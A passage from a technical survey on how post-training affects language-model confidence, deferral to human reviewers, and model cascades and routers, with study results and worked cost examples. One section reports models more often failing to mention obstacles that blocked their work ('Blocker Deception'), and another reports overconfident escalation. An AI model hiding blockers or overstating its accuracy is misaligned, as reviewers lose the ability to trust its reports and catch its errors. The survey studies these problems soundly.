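| HotpotQA | 900 | 41 | 47 | 47 | 38 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 251 | 267 | 240 | 229 |
| Mathematics | 750 | 122 | 140 | 116 | 109 |
| Mathematics | 900 | 45 | 54 | 43 | 42 |

Replacing the base model with the RLVR version adds between 6 and 18 unreviewed errors per 1,000 cases. This loss is modest, partly because the base model's stated confidence was already a weak guide to which answers were wrong. In the table, increasing reviews from 500 to 900 with the mathematics-trained RLVR version removes four fifths of the unreviewed errors. It also removes four fifths of the unreviewed cases, so the extra reviews catch no more errors than they would if the cases were chosen at random.

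### Why there is nothing to cut

Luo and colleagues also compared average confidence on HotpotQA questions that all three trained versions got right or all three got wrong, so that differences in accuracy would not affect the result.

| Version | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| RLCR | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| RLSR | 0.89 | 0.52 |

A threshold can still separate right answers from wrong ones when the gap in confidence between them is small, as it is for RLVR. If every right answer had a confidence of exactly 1.00 and every wrong one exactly 0.98, a threshold of 0.99 would separate them perfectly. But if many wrong answers also have the maximum score, no threshold can separate them from right answers with the same score.

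Suppose a model states its confidence as either 1.00 or 0.90. It answers 420 of 1,000 cases correctly, all at 1.00, and its 580 wrong answers average 0.98, which means 464 of them are at 1.00 and 116 are at 0.90. The strictest threshold that still accepts any answers is 1.00. It sends the 116 to review and accepts the other 884, of which 52% are wrong.

The measured accuracies fit this second case. On HotpotQA, the RLVR version was right on 45.5% of the tenth of questions where it was most confident. If its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, that accuracy would be close to 100%.

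RLCR had the lowest ECE of the four versions on these questions, 0.05, but its averages were only 0.06 apart. RLSR had an ECE of 0.24 and the widest gap between averages. An operator who chose between the two by ECE would pick RLCR, which lets more errors through at every review level in the table above.

### Holding accuracy fixed on medical questions

Luo and colleagues then tested the three HotpotQA-trained versions on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing and board exams. Each version answered 57% to 59% of the questions correctly. The researchers required 75% accuracy among accepted answers, chose a threshold for each version on 1,272 validation questions, and applied it to 1,273 test questions.

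The RLVR version never reached the target accuracy. Even when its stated confidence was 1.00, it answered only 66.6% of validation questions correctly. Temperature scaling changed the stated confidences but not that accuracy. RLCR reached 81.0% accuracy in validation but fell to 72.2% in the test. RLSR reached 78.9% in both, on 3.0% of the questions.

For a queue that receives 1,000 cases like the test questions, the results imply this division of work:

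| Version | Threshold | Handled automatically | Errors among these | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | None meets the target | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| RLCR | 0.95 | 14 | 4 | 986 |
| RLSR | 1.00 | 30 | 6 | 970 |

A 75% target makes economic sense when an error costs as much as four reviews. RLSR's 6 errors then cost as much as about 25 reviews, and it avoids 30, for a net saving of about 5 reviews in 1,000. RLCR loses slightly more than it saves. All three versions would leave this queue's staffing essentially unchanged.

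The percentages also make the difference between RLCR and RLSR look more certain than it is. In the test, RLCR's threshold accepted 18 answers, and 13 were right. If one more of those had been right, its accuracy would have been above the target. RLSR's threshold accepted 38 answers, and 30 were right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 89% for its accuracy. It also got 30 out of 38 on the validation set. Such an exact match would be rare by chance, but it shouldn't be taken as a sign that the threshold is stable.

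The evidence for RLVR's failure doesn't rest on such small numbers. Luo and colleagues found that an operator can do little with an RLVR model's stated confidence on unfamiliar questions. But they didn't run the base model on MedQA, so we don't know whether its stated confidence would have been more useful.

### Confident errors in screening studies

The usual way of choosing a model can favour one that rarely defers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* made this argument about benchmarks, and *Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems* reports a case from screening studies for systematic reviews, a task with human oversight. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, and screeners decide which studies belong in it. The second paper tested six frontier models on 2,729 studies from five systematic-review datasets.

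Screening tools are usually compared on recall, the share of relevant studies they find. The model with the best recall was among the weakest once the evaluation counted confident errors. It found the relevant studies by confidently including too many irrelevant ones, had the highest rate of confident errors, and almost never deferred.

The proposed metrics count an appropriate deferral as correct and treat only confident wrong answers as failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 studies are relevant. One model includes 98 of them along with 300 irrelevant ones, and defers nothing. Another includes 85 relevant and 40 irrelevant studies, excludes 3 relevant ones, and defers 150, of which 12 are relevant. Ordinary recall is 98% for the first model and 85% for the second. If deferred studies count as correct, the second model's recall rises to 97%, and it makes 43 confident errors, compared with 302 for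 the first.

In the evaluation, the best-calibrated model ranked first on every deference-aware measure, and the order of the models held across the full range of confidence thresholds. It also had the lowest rate of confidently excluding relevant studies. Wrongly excluding a study is more serious than wrongly including one, because someone will read an included study later but may never look at an excluded one again.

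A score of this kind is incomplete without the number of deferrals, because a model that deferred all 1,000 studies would make no confident errors but would also save no work. The scores also come from different models, so they show how much the models vary but not how post-training changed any of them.

### Models that decide for themselves when to hand over

Many agents have no separate program that applies a threshold. The model does part of a task and then either carries on or asks a person, so the threshold is implicit in its behaviour.

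In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured that threshold in eight models. The tasks used records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, and whether readers judged a comment toxic. Each model received a case and a hint about how predictable it was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, then chose in response to a second prompt whether to implement it or escalate. The authors estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates.

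| Family | Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | mini | 53% |
| GPT-5 | nano | 91% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B | 85% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the best threshold is 75%, and no model's threshold was within 5 points of that. On cases where predictions are 80% accurate, GPT-5-mini would act on most, while GPT-5-nano would escalate most. Swapping one model for another could therefore cause a sudden, large change in the number of cases sent for review, and neither model size nor model family predicts whether that number would rise or fall.

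To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy hint from the prompt and measured how often the model escalated. They then found which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method assumes that a model's own unstated estimate affects escalation in the same way as an accuracy figure in the prompt, which may not be true.

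Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. A company using it for both would send too many loan files to human review and too few comments.

Overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the size of the overestimate. If an insurer needs 95% certainty and its model overestimates its chance of being right by 5 points, the model acts on cases where that chance is only 90%. Acting on such a case costs the insurer 10 on average, while a review costs 5.

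Stating the costs in the prompt helped some models. With a cost ratio of four to one, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 62.0% of the time without cost information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% with extended reasoning added. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the costs alone, and to 87.1% with the costs and more reasoning. SFT on worked cost calculations brought Qwen3.5-9B to 100%, including on a held-out dataset. But the prompt in that test supplied the accuracy figure, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without the figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

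In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested 16 models to see whether an agent that is told its own weaknesses will act on that information. Each task had two parts, drawn from different domains. Wang had already measured each model's accuracy by domain and marked the domains below that model's median accuracy as weak. The main measure, the confident failure rate, is the share of weak-domain parts on which the agent went ahead and got the answer wrong.

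| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 |
| Scores plus an instruction on how to use them | 0.514 |
| External router enforces the scores | 0.143 |

Showing the models their scores made no difference. The fall in the last row is partly built into the measure, because a router that takes weak-domain work away from the agent leaves it fewer chances to fail there. (Other totals in the paper, 562 silent failures per 1,000 tasks without the router and 214 with it, put the reduction at 62% instead of 76%.)

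The overall success rate is a fairer test. It rose from 37.3% to 47.5% even though the resolver, which handled the escalated parts, was right only 50.2% of the time. Wang calculates that a resolver with 80% accuracy would raise it by 25 points. But 38.7% of escalations were unnecessary, and in a review queue these would take up reviewers' time.

Wang also reports that a model's calibration did not predict its confident failures once accuracy was taken into account (partial correlation −0.044), but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The analysis used the "MIRROR gap", which is the difference between a model's accuracy when it must also bet on its answer and its accuracy when it answers freely. This gap doesn't take the size of the bet into account, so a measure that compares confidence with accuracy could still predict which agents fail.

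An agent can also keep a case out of the queue by leaving out the reason to escalate it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

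If an insurer's agent can't open an attachment and writes its decision without saying so, a handler who reads only the decision has no reason to look further. A separate log of failed file and tool calls would show the failure even if the agent didn't report it. The comparison covers whole model releases, so it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors they receive

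The workload figures above are calculated as if reviewers catch every error. For the medical queue, that assumption matters more than the threshold. Of the 970 cases that RLSR would send to review, about 400 have wrong answers. If reviewers accept one in ten of those wrong answers, about 40 errors get through, compared with 6 from the automated cases.

A weak reviewer can make a system less accurate. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated imperfect reviewers in an environmental application, using a deferral policy designed for a perfect reviewer. Automation alone was 92.7% accurate. Deferring to a reviewer who is right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%, and deferring to one who is right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Interpolating between these figures suggests that deferral breaks even when the reviewer is right about 93% of the time. Deferral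 that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if the reviewer prevents the most serious errors, but an operator can't tell without measuring the reviewers as well as the model.

Post-training may also affect reviewers by changing the explanations they read. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's explanation helps a reader judge whether its answer is right, which they call error verifiability. A rater first judges each answer alone, and the answers are sorted into four groups by whether they are right and whether the rater judged them correctly. The rater then judges again with the explanation, and the score is the average accuracy over the four groups. Because each group has equal weight, a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even when the model is nearly always right.

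Zhu and colleagues followed two model families, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final release. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while verifiability hardly changed. On grade-school mathematics, verifiability peaked after SFT and fell after DPO, mainly on wrong answers.

The share of wrong answers that raters caught fell most clearly for Tulu's answers that had looked right without an explanation. Raters who saw the explanation caught 71.7% of these after SFT and 60.2% after DPO. In a queue that receives 100 such answers, the number missed would rise from about 28 to 40.

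Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference tuning makes all explanations more fluent and so removes cues that something is wrong. Alternatively, a more accurate model may make its remaining errors on harder questions, where anyone would find them harder to spot. Comparing the two versions on questions that both got wrong would help separate these causes, but with 200 questions per benchmark, that group is small.

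The raters in this comparison were language models. In a separate check, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-style problems and were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference is about 4 judgments in 152, which is too few to conclude that explanations do harm, but the results show no sign that they helped. The language models' judgments agreed only moderately with the students', so the drop after DPO may be larger or smaller for people.

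Hedged wording did not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues used token probability, stated confidence and P(True) to select a model's least confident explanations, then had the model rewrite them to sound uncertain. This usually raised the score by less than 0.02, and rewriting every explanation worked about as well as rewriting only the least confident ones.

New information did help. For mathematics, comparing each explanation with several other attempts and rewriting it to point out disagreements raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, having a stronger model check the individual claims and mark the doubtful ones raised it by 0.03 to 0.09. A review screen could show these disagreements and doubtful claims next to the model's answer.

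### Evidence from people reviewing cases

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) presents a deferral system for radiologists' reports on spinal MRI scans. The model decides whether a report describes a narrowing at each level of the lower spine. When it is unsure, it passes the case to a person, along with its best reason for the diagnosis and its best reason against it.

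In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds judged the 30 least certain of 540 test cases. They answered first, and saw the model's reasons only if they disagreed with the model. Every participant became more accurate with this guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They also changed their answers more appropriately than chance would explain, which suggests they weren't simply deferring to the model.

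The design may explain why these participants differed from Zhu and colleagues' students. Participants learned that the model disagreed with them, which is useful even without reasons, and they saw arguments on both sides. But when a participant and the model made the same mistake, nothing prompted the participant to reconsider. The participants were not spinal specialists, so hospital reviewers might gain less.

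In the same project, further training improved the signal. Strong and colleagues took a 13-billion-parameter model that had already been through DPO and fine-tuned it on the reports. Averaged over all deferral rates, accuracy using the model's stated probability rose from 89.7% to 98.8%. ECE barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27.

However, about 95% of the correct labels were negative, so always answering "no narrowing" would have been right about 95% of the time. The original model's stated probability did worse than that. A classifier trained on the original model's internal states already reached 99.5%, leaving little for fine-tuning to add.

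*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers checking court filings in which a creditor asks the court to rule in its favor because the defendant never responded. Reviewers were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time with an AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages. The filings contained few defects, so for several legal requirements the change in how many defects reviewers found reflects only one or two cases. The study compared people with and without an assistant, so it helps estimate how long a review takes, but not what would be missed if people reviewed only cases below a confidence threshold.

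None of these studies measures how much a working review queue loses when its model is post-trained. Luo and colleagues compared a base model with trained versions, but no one reviewed the deferred answers. The medical and court studies had human reviewers but didn't compare a queue before and after post-training. The content moderation test in *Act or Escalate?* used stored labels, not moderators at work. An estimate for a real queue therefore has to combine error rates from one kind of study with reviewer performance from another.

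An operator can't tell from a review queue's records how often the model is wrong on cases that bypass the queue. If an insurer's handlers review 600 of 1,000 files, their corrections show how often the model was wrong on those 600. Unless someone also regularly reviews a random sample of the other 400, an increase in errors among them would show up only later, in complaints and overpayments.

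## Estimating what a model cascade or router loses

When a second model replaces the human reviewer, the loss depends on both models. A cascade loses accuracy when it keeps a confident wrong answer from the small model. It wastes money when it escalates a query that the small model got right or that the large model also gets wrong.

A cascade runs the small model first and uses its answer to decide whether to call a larger one, while a router picks a model before any has answered. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) popularized cascades. According to Pishehvar and colleagues, it learned confidence thresholds for a set of commercial models and cut costs heavily at the same quality. RouteLLM is a router trained on preference data.

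Post-training the small model immediately changes which queries a cascade with a fixed threshold escalates. A router that reads only the question keeps making the same choices, even if the small model can now answer queries it used to fail. (A router can also read the small model's confidence in its first token, which RLVR reversed in the experiment by Li, Du and colleagues.)

### A worked example

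Suppose a cascade receives 1,000 queries and escalates 20% of them. The small model is right on 80% of the queries, and the large model has a 95% chance of being right on any query.

If the confidence signal ranks perfectly, the 200 escalated queries are exactly the ones the small model gets wrong. The large model answers 190 of them correctly, which with the small model's 800 correct answers makes 990, or 99%. If the signal ranks no better than chance, the 200 are a random sample. The small model gets 640 of the other 800 right and the large model again gets 190, for a total of 830, or 83%. Both cascades cost the same. If a large-model call costs 10 and a small-model call costs 1, the total is 3,000, compared with 10,000 for sending every query straight to the large model.

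A cascade with perfect ranking is more accurate than the large model's 95% because it keeps the small model's right answers, including some that the large model would have missed. This advantage depends on the two models making unrelated errors. If all 50 of the large model's errors fell among the 200 queries that the small model also gets wrong, perfect ranking would give 95%. Random escalation would still give 83%, so a signal could add at most 12 points instead of 16.

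### Why overconfidence looks like a saving

Real signals fall between these extremes. Suppose that before post-training, 140 of the 200 escalated answers are wrong. Post-training then raises the small model's confidence without changing its accuracy. The operator leaves the threshold alone, so only 80 queries now fall below it.

| Small model | Escalated | Wrong answers among these | Cascade accuracy | Cost |
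|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 200 | 140 | 93.0% | 3,000 |
| More confident, same ranking | 80 | 64 | 86.0% | 1,800 |
| More confident, no ranking | 80 | 16 | 81.2% | 1,800 |

The bill falls by 40%, so an operator who tracks only spending would think the system had improved. At one cent per large-model call, the version with the same ranking saves $1.20 and makes 70 more errors, a saving of less than two cents per extra error. Adjusting the escalation threshold until 200 queries again go to the large model restores accuracy to 93% if the ranking is unchanged, but only raises it to 83% if the ranking has changed.

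The same pattern appears with a measured signal, in the counts that Huang and colleagues reported for Mistral-7B. At the 0.95 threshold, a cascade would escalate 889 of 1,000 questions with the base version and 753 with the instruct version, a 15% drop. If the large model is right 95% of the time, the cascade's errors would double, from about 49 with the base version to about 99 with the instruct version.

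*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) simulated a system in which a small model emits a noisy signal as it works, and the system escalates when the estimated chance of success gets too low. Giving 30% of the failing cases signals that looked like those of successes lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%. The simulation assumed that the large model is right 90% of the time however hard the query is, so the size of the loss applies only to that setting.

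### When the small model's confidence is enough

Escalating a query is worthwhile when the large model's chance of answering correctly exceeds the small model's by enough to justify the extra cost. The small model's confidence estimates only its own chance. Suppose the small model has a 50% chance of answering one query correctly and the large model has a 95% chance, while on a second query their chances are 30% and 35%. A confidence threshold escalates the second query first, although escalation raises the chance of a correct answer by 45 percentage points on the first query and only 5 on the second.

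Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when this matters in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). One of their alternatives trains the deferral score to predict the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. If the next model is equally likely to be correct on every query, that difference varies only with the current model's correctness, and the best rule available is a threshold on a confidence signal that ranks queries well.

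In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared the two training targets using eight models and five benchmarks. When a classifier read the text of the prompt and response, training it to predict the difference instead of the small model's correctness raised the cascade's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks and had no effect on the fifth. When the classifier read token probabilities, a combination that follows Gupta and colleagues, the gain was at most 0.6 points. On two of the five benchmarks, an untrained score of how concentrated the token probabilities were still outperformed the best text classifier.

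In one medical research study, the small model's confidence was good but escalation still failed. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model to read clinical trial reports and decide whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it or made no significant difference. The model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test questions, with an ECE of 0.017. Of the 80% of answers it was most confident in, only 2.6% were wrong.

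The fallback was Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model that had no training on this task and was right 87.5% of the time.

| Share deferred | Accuracy, least confident first | Accuracy, random deferral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% |

Li claims no improvement at 10% deferral, where the difference is 8 questions. At 30% and 50%, deferring the least confident answers was worse than deferring at random, because Gemma was less accurate than the small model on the questions it received. In the least confident fifth, which had 243 questions, the small model was right on about 74% and Gemma on about 69%. The small model's low confidence did correctly identify hard questions, but they were hard for Gemma too. Across the whole test, Gemma corrected 37 of the small model's errors but was wrong on 100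 questions that the small model got right. The same confidence signal could still work well with a human reviewer who is more accurate than either model.

### From a change in AUROC to lost accuracy

Bouchard derived a formula for how much a confidence signal adds to a cascade. For each of the two models, compute

accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × (AUROC − 0.5),

where the AUROC measures how well the small model's confidence predicts whether that model is right. The small model's value minus the large model's value is the gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates.

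In the worked example with perfect ranking, the small model's value is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08. The large model's errors are unrelated to the small model's confidence, so that confidence predicts them with an AUROC of 0.5, and the large model's value is zero. The average gain is therefore 8 points, half of the 16-point gain at the best escalation rate. If the large model errs only on queries the small model also gets wrong, that AUROC rises to 0.92 and the average gain drops to 6 points.

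The formula makes it possible to estimate what post-training costs a cascade. Ma and colleagues and Damani and colleagues measured one model's accuracy and AUROC before and after RLVR, but they didn't run a cascade. If the large model's errors are unrelated to the small model's confidence, their figures imply these average gains over random escalation:

| Study and signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
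| Ma and colleagues, token probability, mathematics | 6.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Ma and colleagues, stated confidence, mathematics | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Damani and colleagues, stated confidence, six unfamiliar datasets | 1.0 point | 0 |

A cascade that escalates based on stated confidence loses most or all of its advantage over random escalation, while one that uses token probability keeps most of it. The cascade could still become more accurate overall if the small model improves enough. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the small model became 11 points more accurate. Averaged over all escalation rates, this adds about 5.5 points to the cascade's accuracy, more than the 1.9 points lost to weaker stated confidence. On Damani and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so the cascade would become slightly worse.

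These losses are inferred, since none of the experiments sent the trained model's uncertain answers to a larger one. The cascade studies by Pishehvar and colleagues, Bouchard and others measured working cascades but didn't compare the same small model before and after post-training.

Bouchard's formula also helps explain why longer cascades add so little. In the experiments, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. A third model did help on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence scores were simulated to have an AUROC of 0.9 and to depend only on whether the current model was right. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, even at the same AUROC. With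 such scores, a cascade escalates many queries that the later models also get wrong.

### Controls for an escalation signal

A high AUROC can also be misleading because it depends on what counts as a useful escalation. Pishehvar and colleagues, a team at Cisco, tested signals against three definitions:

- The small model is wrong.
- The small model is wrong and the large model is right, so escalation fixes the answer.
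- The large model is right, whatever the small model does.

The experiment used Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters on 250 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The small model wrote ten answers to each problem, and semantic entropy measured how much those answers disagreed. The table gives the AUROC for each definition. Because these signals measure uncertainty, the last column gives the AUROC for predicting that the large model is wrong.

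| Signal | Small model wrong | Escalation fixes the answer | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Token probability | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors well but was less accurate at predicting which ones the large model would fix. Both models failed on 43% of the problems, and the small model's answers vary on those just as they do on problems that only the large model can solve. An AUROC of 0.87 for predicting errors therefore does not imply the same AUROC for predicting useful escalations.

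The last row of the table is a control. On an earlier benchmark of made-up arithmetic problems, semantic entropy reached AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, which Pishehvar and colleagues accepted as a success. They then scored each problem by its number of digits times its number of operations, both of which a simple text search can extract. That score reached 0.839 and 0.830, so sampling ten model answers per question had added nothing beyond what was already in the question. On GSM8K, they estimated difficulty from the number of calculation steps in the official solution. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.222 higher than this estimate's, even though the estimate relied on the solution, which a working system would never have.

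Another check is to measure the share of queries that only the small model gets right, which is the most a perfect escalation rule could gain over always using the large model. This possible gain was 2.1 points on the made-up arithmetic, 8.8 points on GSM8K, and zero on a pilot sample from PopQA. Most of the PopQA failures involved obscure facts that neither model could supply, so they called for a search tool instead of a larger model.

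On GSM8K, the small model alone solved 37.2% of the problems and the large model alone solved 48.4%. The cascade solved 52.8% when it escalated 56% of the problems, while escalating the same share at random solved 43.5%. Both models' accuracy is low for problems of this kind, and the experiment stopped every answer at 256 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. With a higher limit, the cascade's lead over the large model might shrink.

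### When the signal costs more than it saves

The GSM8K cascade was more accurate than the large model but also more expensive. Suppose the small model writes k answers to every query at a cost of 1 each, a large-model answer costs γ, and the system escalates a share r of the queries. The cascade then costs k + rγ per query, while the large model alone costs γ. Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that the cascade is cheaper only when

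γ > k / (1 − r).

If a cascade draws ten samples from the small model for each query and escalates 30% of queries, it saves money only when the large model costs more than 14.3 times as much per answer as the small one. Judging by parameter counts, the 12-billion-parameter model cost about 12 times as much, so the cascade could not save money at that escalation rate. At its most accurate setting, the cascade cost 16.7 times as much per query as a single small-model answer, which is 39% more than sending every query to the large model. With a signal that comes with a single answer, such as token probability, a cascade with the same escalation rate saves money once the large model costs more than 1.43 times as much as the small one.

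Using fewer samples solved the problem. With five samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.865, almost the same as the 0.862 with ten in the same experiment, but with three samples it fell to 0.791. Combining five-sample semantic entropy with token probability reached 50.8% accuracy while escalating 40% of the problems, at a cost of 9.8. That is 18% cheaper and 2.4 points more accurate than the large model alone.

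Pishehvar and colleagues also tried a router that needs no sampling. They stored the graded results of both models on 150 GSM8K problems, and for each new question the router took a vote among the most similar stored ones. It predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.607 but cost 6.8 per query. (This leaves out the small model's own answers to the queries it keeps, which would add about 0.4.)

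On the made-up arithmetic problems, a similar router had predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.518, close to chance. The researchers had predicted this drop before running the test, because problems with similar wording were almost always similarly difficult in the arithmetic set but rarely were in GSM8K. The stored results also come from one pair of models, and Pishehvar and colleagues didn't test whether a router still works after either model is replaced. A team that post-trains its small model should therefore assume it needs to grade the stored questions again.

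### Post-trained models in working cascades

A finished model's confidence can still be useful. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested a cascade that evaluates other models' answers. The first stage is JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed verdict without writing text. JEV compares two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the higher average is below a threshold, the cascade sends both answers to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

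The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs, then applied it unchanged to 1,610 others. These came from RewardBench and from JudgeBench, a harder set that covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They later ran the cascade live on two new sets of difficult questions, choosing a threshold for each from 100 labelled pairs.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
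|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| New sets, live (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Over the first 1,610 pairs, the cascade escalated 31%, cost 41% as much as GPT-6, and was 0.9 points more accurate. On the live sets, where its first stage, JEV, was much weaker, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy by escalating a larger share of pairs, which reduced the savings. The thresholds for the live sets were stricter because the rule for choosing them allowed for sampling error. In simulations, choosing the threshold by measured accuracy alone lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of cases. Requiring the lower confidence bound to stay within two points reduced that to about 5% with 96 labels.

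The same approach failed with other first models. On JudgeBench, a cascade starting with GPT-OSS 120B was 7.4 points less accurate than GPT-6, and one starting with Gemini 3 Flash was 4.4 points less accurate. Both cascades had stayed within the two-point limit on accuracy loss on the 96 pairs used to select their thresholds, but only 32 of those pairs came from JudgeBench. A cascade starting with GPT-4.1 mini stayed within one point of GPT-6, but the smaller model's confidence was so uninformative that the cascade accepted only 8% of its JudgeBench verdicts and saved 2% of the fee.

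JEV also makes more high-confidence errors when the worse answer is more elaborately written. In those cases, 7.9% of its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. A cascade keeps these wrong verdicts because their confidence is high. JEV's developer hasn't published how it trained the model, so we can't tell from these results whether its confidence was preserved through post-training or came from training designed to produce it.

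*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) tested a cascade of two instruction-tuned models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, on 75,000 queries from a photo-management system. The models extracted details such as the camera and lens from each query. The confidence signal was the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest candidates for each token, averaged over the output. Kotte used isotonic regression to convert this average into an estimated chance of error, which reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03.

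Kotte reports that the cascade costs 31% less than the large model, with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.932 for the large model alone and 0.847 for the small one. F1 penalizes both missed and falsely extracted details. But the cost formula counts only the model that supplies each final answer, even though the small model runs on every query. The reported cost of 2.08 small-model calls per query implies that about 53% of queries were escalated. Including the small model's call on those queries raises the cost to 2.61, compared with 3.02 for the large model, and reduces the saving to 13%.

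The results also don't support Kotte's conclusion that calibration matters more than choosing the threshold. One of the baselines put a conformal threshold on the raw signal and cost 2.18. Recalibration doesn't reorder the queries, so the difference can come only from ties or from the methods' choice of threshold. The cascade does show that token probabilities from a post-trained model can identify queries worth escalating. The large model scored 0.928 on the escalated queries, almost the same as its overall score, so few queries were difficult for both models.

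### Escalating during a task

An agent may take dozens of steps, so a system that waits for it to finish before escalating can waste a lot of computation on a failed attempt. Shaikh tested earlier escalation on 257 short Python tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A classifier estimated the small model's chance of success from running averages of its token probabilities. The classifier's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so escalating earlier means relying on a less reliable estimate.

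Early escalation still used 30% fewer tokens than escalating after the small model had finished, at the same 75% accuracy, because the system abandoned many attempts that were going to fail. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, so the difference in cost could be quite different. The large model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, which limited any cascade of the two to 83.3% accuracy.

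Token probabilities were much less useful in longer tasks. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. For two small models, the best signal based on token probabilities predicted failure during the task with an AUROC of 0.49 and 0.54. A score that compared the model's internal states with those from its past successes and failures reached 0.61 and 0.58, which is still weak.

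Even so, escalating by internal states beat random escalation by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points across four small models, with Claude Opus 5 as the large model. The gain was largest for Qwen3.5-35B, which succeeded on 37.4% of the tasks alone and 73.7% in the cascade. Opus alone succeeded on 72.9% and cost 24% more than the cascade. But Wang and colleagues also had the small model monitor Opus after the handover and prompt it to reconsider doubtful steps. Without this check, the cascade succeeded on 67.9% of the tasks. Random escalation succeeded on 61.7%, about what would be expected if Opus handled a random share of the tasks without supervision. So roughly half of the 11.9-point gain came from choosing when to escalate, and the rest from checking Opus's work.

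## Choosing a signal and resetting the threshold without retraining

A team that can't retrain its model can still use a different confidence signal, rescale the scores it has, or move the threshold. Each fixes a different fault, and some are unavailable when the model runs on a provider's servers.

### Which models return token probabilities

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can read every token probability. When a team uses a model through an API, the provider decides what to return. OpenAI, for example, returns token log probabilities ("logprobs") only for some models and settings.

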